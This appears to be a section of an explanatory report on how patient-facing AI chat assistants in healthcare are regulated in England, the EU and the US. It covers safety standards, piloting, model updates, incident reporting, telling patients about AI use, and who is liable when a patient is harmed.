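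In all three places, the device rules leave many decisions to the health service, including how many clinicians to put on duty and how soon they read the messages.

### Before launch

England has a second set of rules that can cover software that doesn't meet the definition of a medical device. Standard DCB0129 applies to the makers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them, including GP practices. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior registered clinician with training in risk management, and keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how it would affect a patient and what reduces the risk. The officer then sets out the evidence in a safety case, an argument that the system is safe enough to use.

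For an advice chat, one hazard would be a patient mislabelling a heart problem as heartburn. The maker might list two controls: the assistant asks about exertion, and a GP reads every message within 15 minutes. Only the health service can provide the second control. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the health service has the right to ask for the maker's safety case, which lists any controls the maker has passed on to it. A practice that closes at 6.30 pm would learn from the safety case that it cannot safely leave the chat running all evening.

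Many practices have nobody qualified to do this work. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* suggests that they ask their commissioning organisation or local network of practices for help, but the practice remains responsible for the safe use of the software.

The same page describes both standards as mandatory, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies still need only "have regard to" the present versions. Parliament has changed the law so that future versions can require full compliance, from IT suppliers as well as health services. Participants in 11 focus groups in 2025 wanted compulsory standards and named AI as a gap in the current ones. The consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*.

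In the EU, the AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that need an outside certificate. The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The maker must also collect performance data throughout the system's life. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage. Until then, the ordinary device rules apply to a chat like Mo if it qualifies as a device.

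The United States moved towards lighter rules in 2026. On 6 January, the FDA revised its guidance on decision support, after critics of the 2022 version argued that it went beyond the statute and held back new products. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did so without asking for public comment. The FDA's commissioner presented the change as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI. A day later, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Developers of patient-facing LLMs therefore have to work out from general rules how federal law applies to them, even if they hold a state waiver like Doctronic's.

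### During a pilot

A pilot may also be research, which brings in ethics review and rules on consent. Brodeur and colleagues' Boston study was clearly research, but a GP practice that switches on a new AI chat for a tenth of its patients might call a similar step service improvement. In *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), the Health Research Authority, which oversees British research ethics, calls for more clarity about when work on AI counts as research. Until this is clearer, a service that randomises patients or withholds something from a comparison group should ask an ethics committee before it starts.

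The MHRA runs the AI Airlock, a test scheme for difficult cases in which companies and regulators work through a product's legal problems together. Its second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, accepted seven of 51 applicants, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). One was Numan, whose conversational AI supports people who are trying to lose weight. The case was meant to establish when such a product becomes a medical device rather than wellness support. The Airlock's reports are not formal guidance, so other companies cannot rely on them as rulings. A third phase, launched on 6 October 2026, concentrates on monitoring after sale, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*.

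Britain may go further and make staged rollout part of the approval. In recommendations published on 10 September, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the government, proposes that the MHRA give new AI models a provisional authorisation. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. A model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and gain fuller authorisation by performing well in real care.

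Under the commission's plan, a regulator would decide whether an assistant was ready for the next stage. This would address a weakness of the rollouts described so far, as Alan set Mo's milestones itself and did not publish them. But early deployment might go through health services that can show they are ready for AI, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. These services will tend to be large and well staffed, so the first results may be a poor guide for a practice with two GPs. The recommendations have no legal force yet, and the government has not responded to them.

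### When the model changes

Device law developed around products that stay the same after approval. For products that will change, the FDA lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one, and what the risks are. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one.

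The plan suits limited changes, such as adjusting a threshold or retraining on new data. It probably could not cover a complete switch of base model, like the one midway through the Boston study, because the maker would have to describe a model that its supplier may not have built yet. In Britain, the MHRA still lists guidance on such plans as something to be developed.

A plan also needs a sensible pass mark. The Airlock found in all three of its areas of work that statistical significance differs from clinical importance. Suppose the old version of a chat recognises 95 of 100 simulated emergencies, and the new one recognises 88 of another 100. That difference is not statistically significant at the usual level, so a plan that forbids only statistically significant deterioration would allow the update, even though it may miss more than twice as many emergencies. With 100,000 cases for each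 version, a trivial difference can fail the test. The maker should state the largest acceptable drop in performance in advance, then test enough cases to detect it.

Software's legal status can change without an announced update. The Airlock found that LLM products without active guardrails may start doing things outside their intended purpose. For example, a tool meant to tidy up a nurse's wording might begin adding advice about doses. The MHRA does not treat every stray output as a new purpose, but it expects makers to prevent such behaviour by design and to use warnings only as a last resort. A health service can help detect it by checking a sample of drafts for advice that was not in the clinician's notes.

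### After an incident

If a product counts as a medical device in Britain, its maker must register it, monitor it after sale and tell the regulator when it may have seriously harmed a patient, as Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* explains. English practices should also record safety incidents. When an incident matters beyond the practice, NHS England advises reporting it to the maker, the commissioner and the national service for learning from patient safety events.

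The maker can report only what it hears about, and harmed patients may never contact it. A contract can partly address this by requiring the service to tell the maker about suspected harm within a day, and requiring the maker to keep the conversation and the version number.

In the US, hospitals and many outpatient centres must report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices. Doctors' offices, including family practices, are exempt, though it is prudent for them to report voluntarily. If a product falls outside the legal definition of a device, no one has to report under these rules.

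Patients in Britain may eventually be able to look up such incidents. The national commission wants the public to be able to search for safety information on each AI device, and it recommends financial penalties for makers who break the rules.

### Telling patients

Some laws require a service to tell patients that they are dealing with AI. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information to say in the message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. In a chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The law exempts messages about appointments and bills, as well as messages that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed.

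The advice chat therefore has to carry the notice, while a draft that a nurse has read can go out without one. If the nurse sends a draft unread, the exemption does not apply, but the patient cannot know that. The exemption gives clinics a reason to have every message reviewed, but also to describe a quick click as a review.

Since August 2026, a general rule in the EU's AI Act has required that people be able to tell when they are talking to an AI. Britain's commission also wants services to inform patients when AI is part of their care.

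### Who is liable when a patient is harmed

An AI assistant has no legal personality, so a patient can only sue a person or an organisation. Suppose the woman with heartburn gets advice from the chat to take an antacid and then suffers lasting heart damage. She might have a claim against any of three parties, depending on what went wrong.

If a GP read the conversation in time and did not correct the advice, the patient could argue that the GP was negligent. A court would ask whether a reasonably competent GP would have noticed the danger from the information on the screen. In England, a state scheme pays most negligence claims that arise from GPs' NHS work, so the GP would seldom pay personally, but the General Medical Council could still investigate the GP.

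The health service is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be at fault itself, for example if it ran the chat at night with nobody on duty, ignored a control in the developer's safety case or left a known fault in place. The developer could be liable for negligence or under product liability law, for instance if the assistant was supposed to ask about exertion and did not.

Several parties can share liability, but the patient must still prove causation. If a 15-minute difference in the ambulance's arrival would not have changed the patient's harm, a claim over those 15 minutes fails, however bad the advice was.

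Product liability claims can be easier for patients, because they have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. It has long been uncertain whether software counts as a product. Under a new EU directive it does, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive also lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which would greatly help a patient who cannot examine how an LLM works.

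Liability claims in the United States depend mainly on state law, and courts differ on whether software is a product. A developer whose tool only advises doctors can argue that the doctor stood between the software and the patient and should have caught the error. Makers of prescription drugs have used a similar argument for decades. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that writes to patients directly.

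Uncertainty about regulation and liability slows adoption. The *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that members agreed unclear liability was a significant barrier. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, and 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation is enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls are not typical of the public, but they include many who would have to work under the rules. In its final recommendations, the commission asks health departments to ensure that patients can get redress after substandard care.

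The commission also wants contracts to set out what the maker and the health service will each do to control risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". For an advice chat, the contract should settle at least who tests a new model, who must be told about it beforehand, and who pays if an untested update injures someone. However the contract divides the cost, the patient keeps the right to sue either party for negligence.

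### Should the reviewing clinician carry the blame?

Several of these rules rely heavily on a clinician to check the AI's work. Critics object that a nominal review shifts blame to someone who cannot check the work properly. In Britain, this became a practical dispute after the MHRA confirmed in July 2026 that tools which only transcribe, summarise or draft letters for review are not medical devices. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* notes that suppliers previously had to register their tools as class I devices to join an NHS-approved list. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed at the reliance on doctors to judge products they had never been trained to assess.

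NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says clinicians are professionally responsible for what these tools collect on their behalf. A doctor can therefore be answerable for the output of software that no device regulator has examined. The loss of class I registration may matter less than it seems, because manufacturers in that class mostly certify their own products, a practice the national commission criticised. The objection about training and time is harder to answer, because doctors missed so many of the planted errors in Biro's experiment. The MHRA warns against treating human oversight as a "fixed" safety control, since scrutiny tends to fade.

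The opposing view is that patients are safer when a named person is responsible for their care. A meeting reported by Harvard Medical School recommended that clinicians remain legally responsible for care. A doctor who is accountable for a message has a reason to read it and to refuse a tool that produces bad ones. The patient also knows whom to ask for an explanation. If responsibility belonged only to "the system", the clinic could blame the developer, the developer could blame its model supplier, and a patient with a small claim might give up.

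Both arguments are sound. The reply justifies putting somebody in charge of each patient's care, but not making that person bear the consequences of a workload that someone else set. If a nurse has half an hour to check 50 drafts, she has 36 seconds for each, which is too little to read the patient's message and look up a kidney result. The manager who planned that half hour and the maker who promised that nurses would catch the errors have more control over the outcome than she does.

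HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from England's health safety investigator, similarly supports clear lines of accountability but does not treat managing AI's risks as the job of any one organisation. The AI Act requires that whoever oversees the system has competence, training, authority and support, which is a good test of whether a review is real. A service can apply this test now, rather than in 2028, by recording how long each reviewer had, what information was on the screen and whether the reviewer could switch the assistant off. Those records would also help a court decide whether the reviewer was careless or had been given an impossible task.
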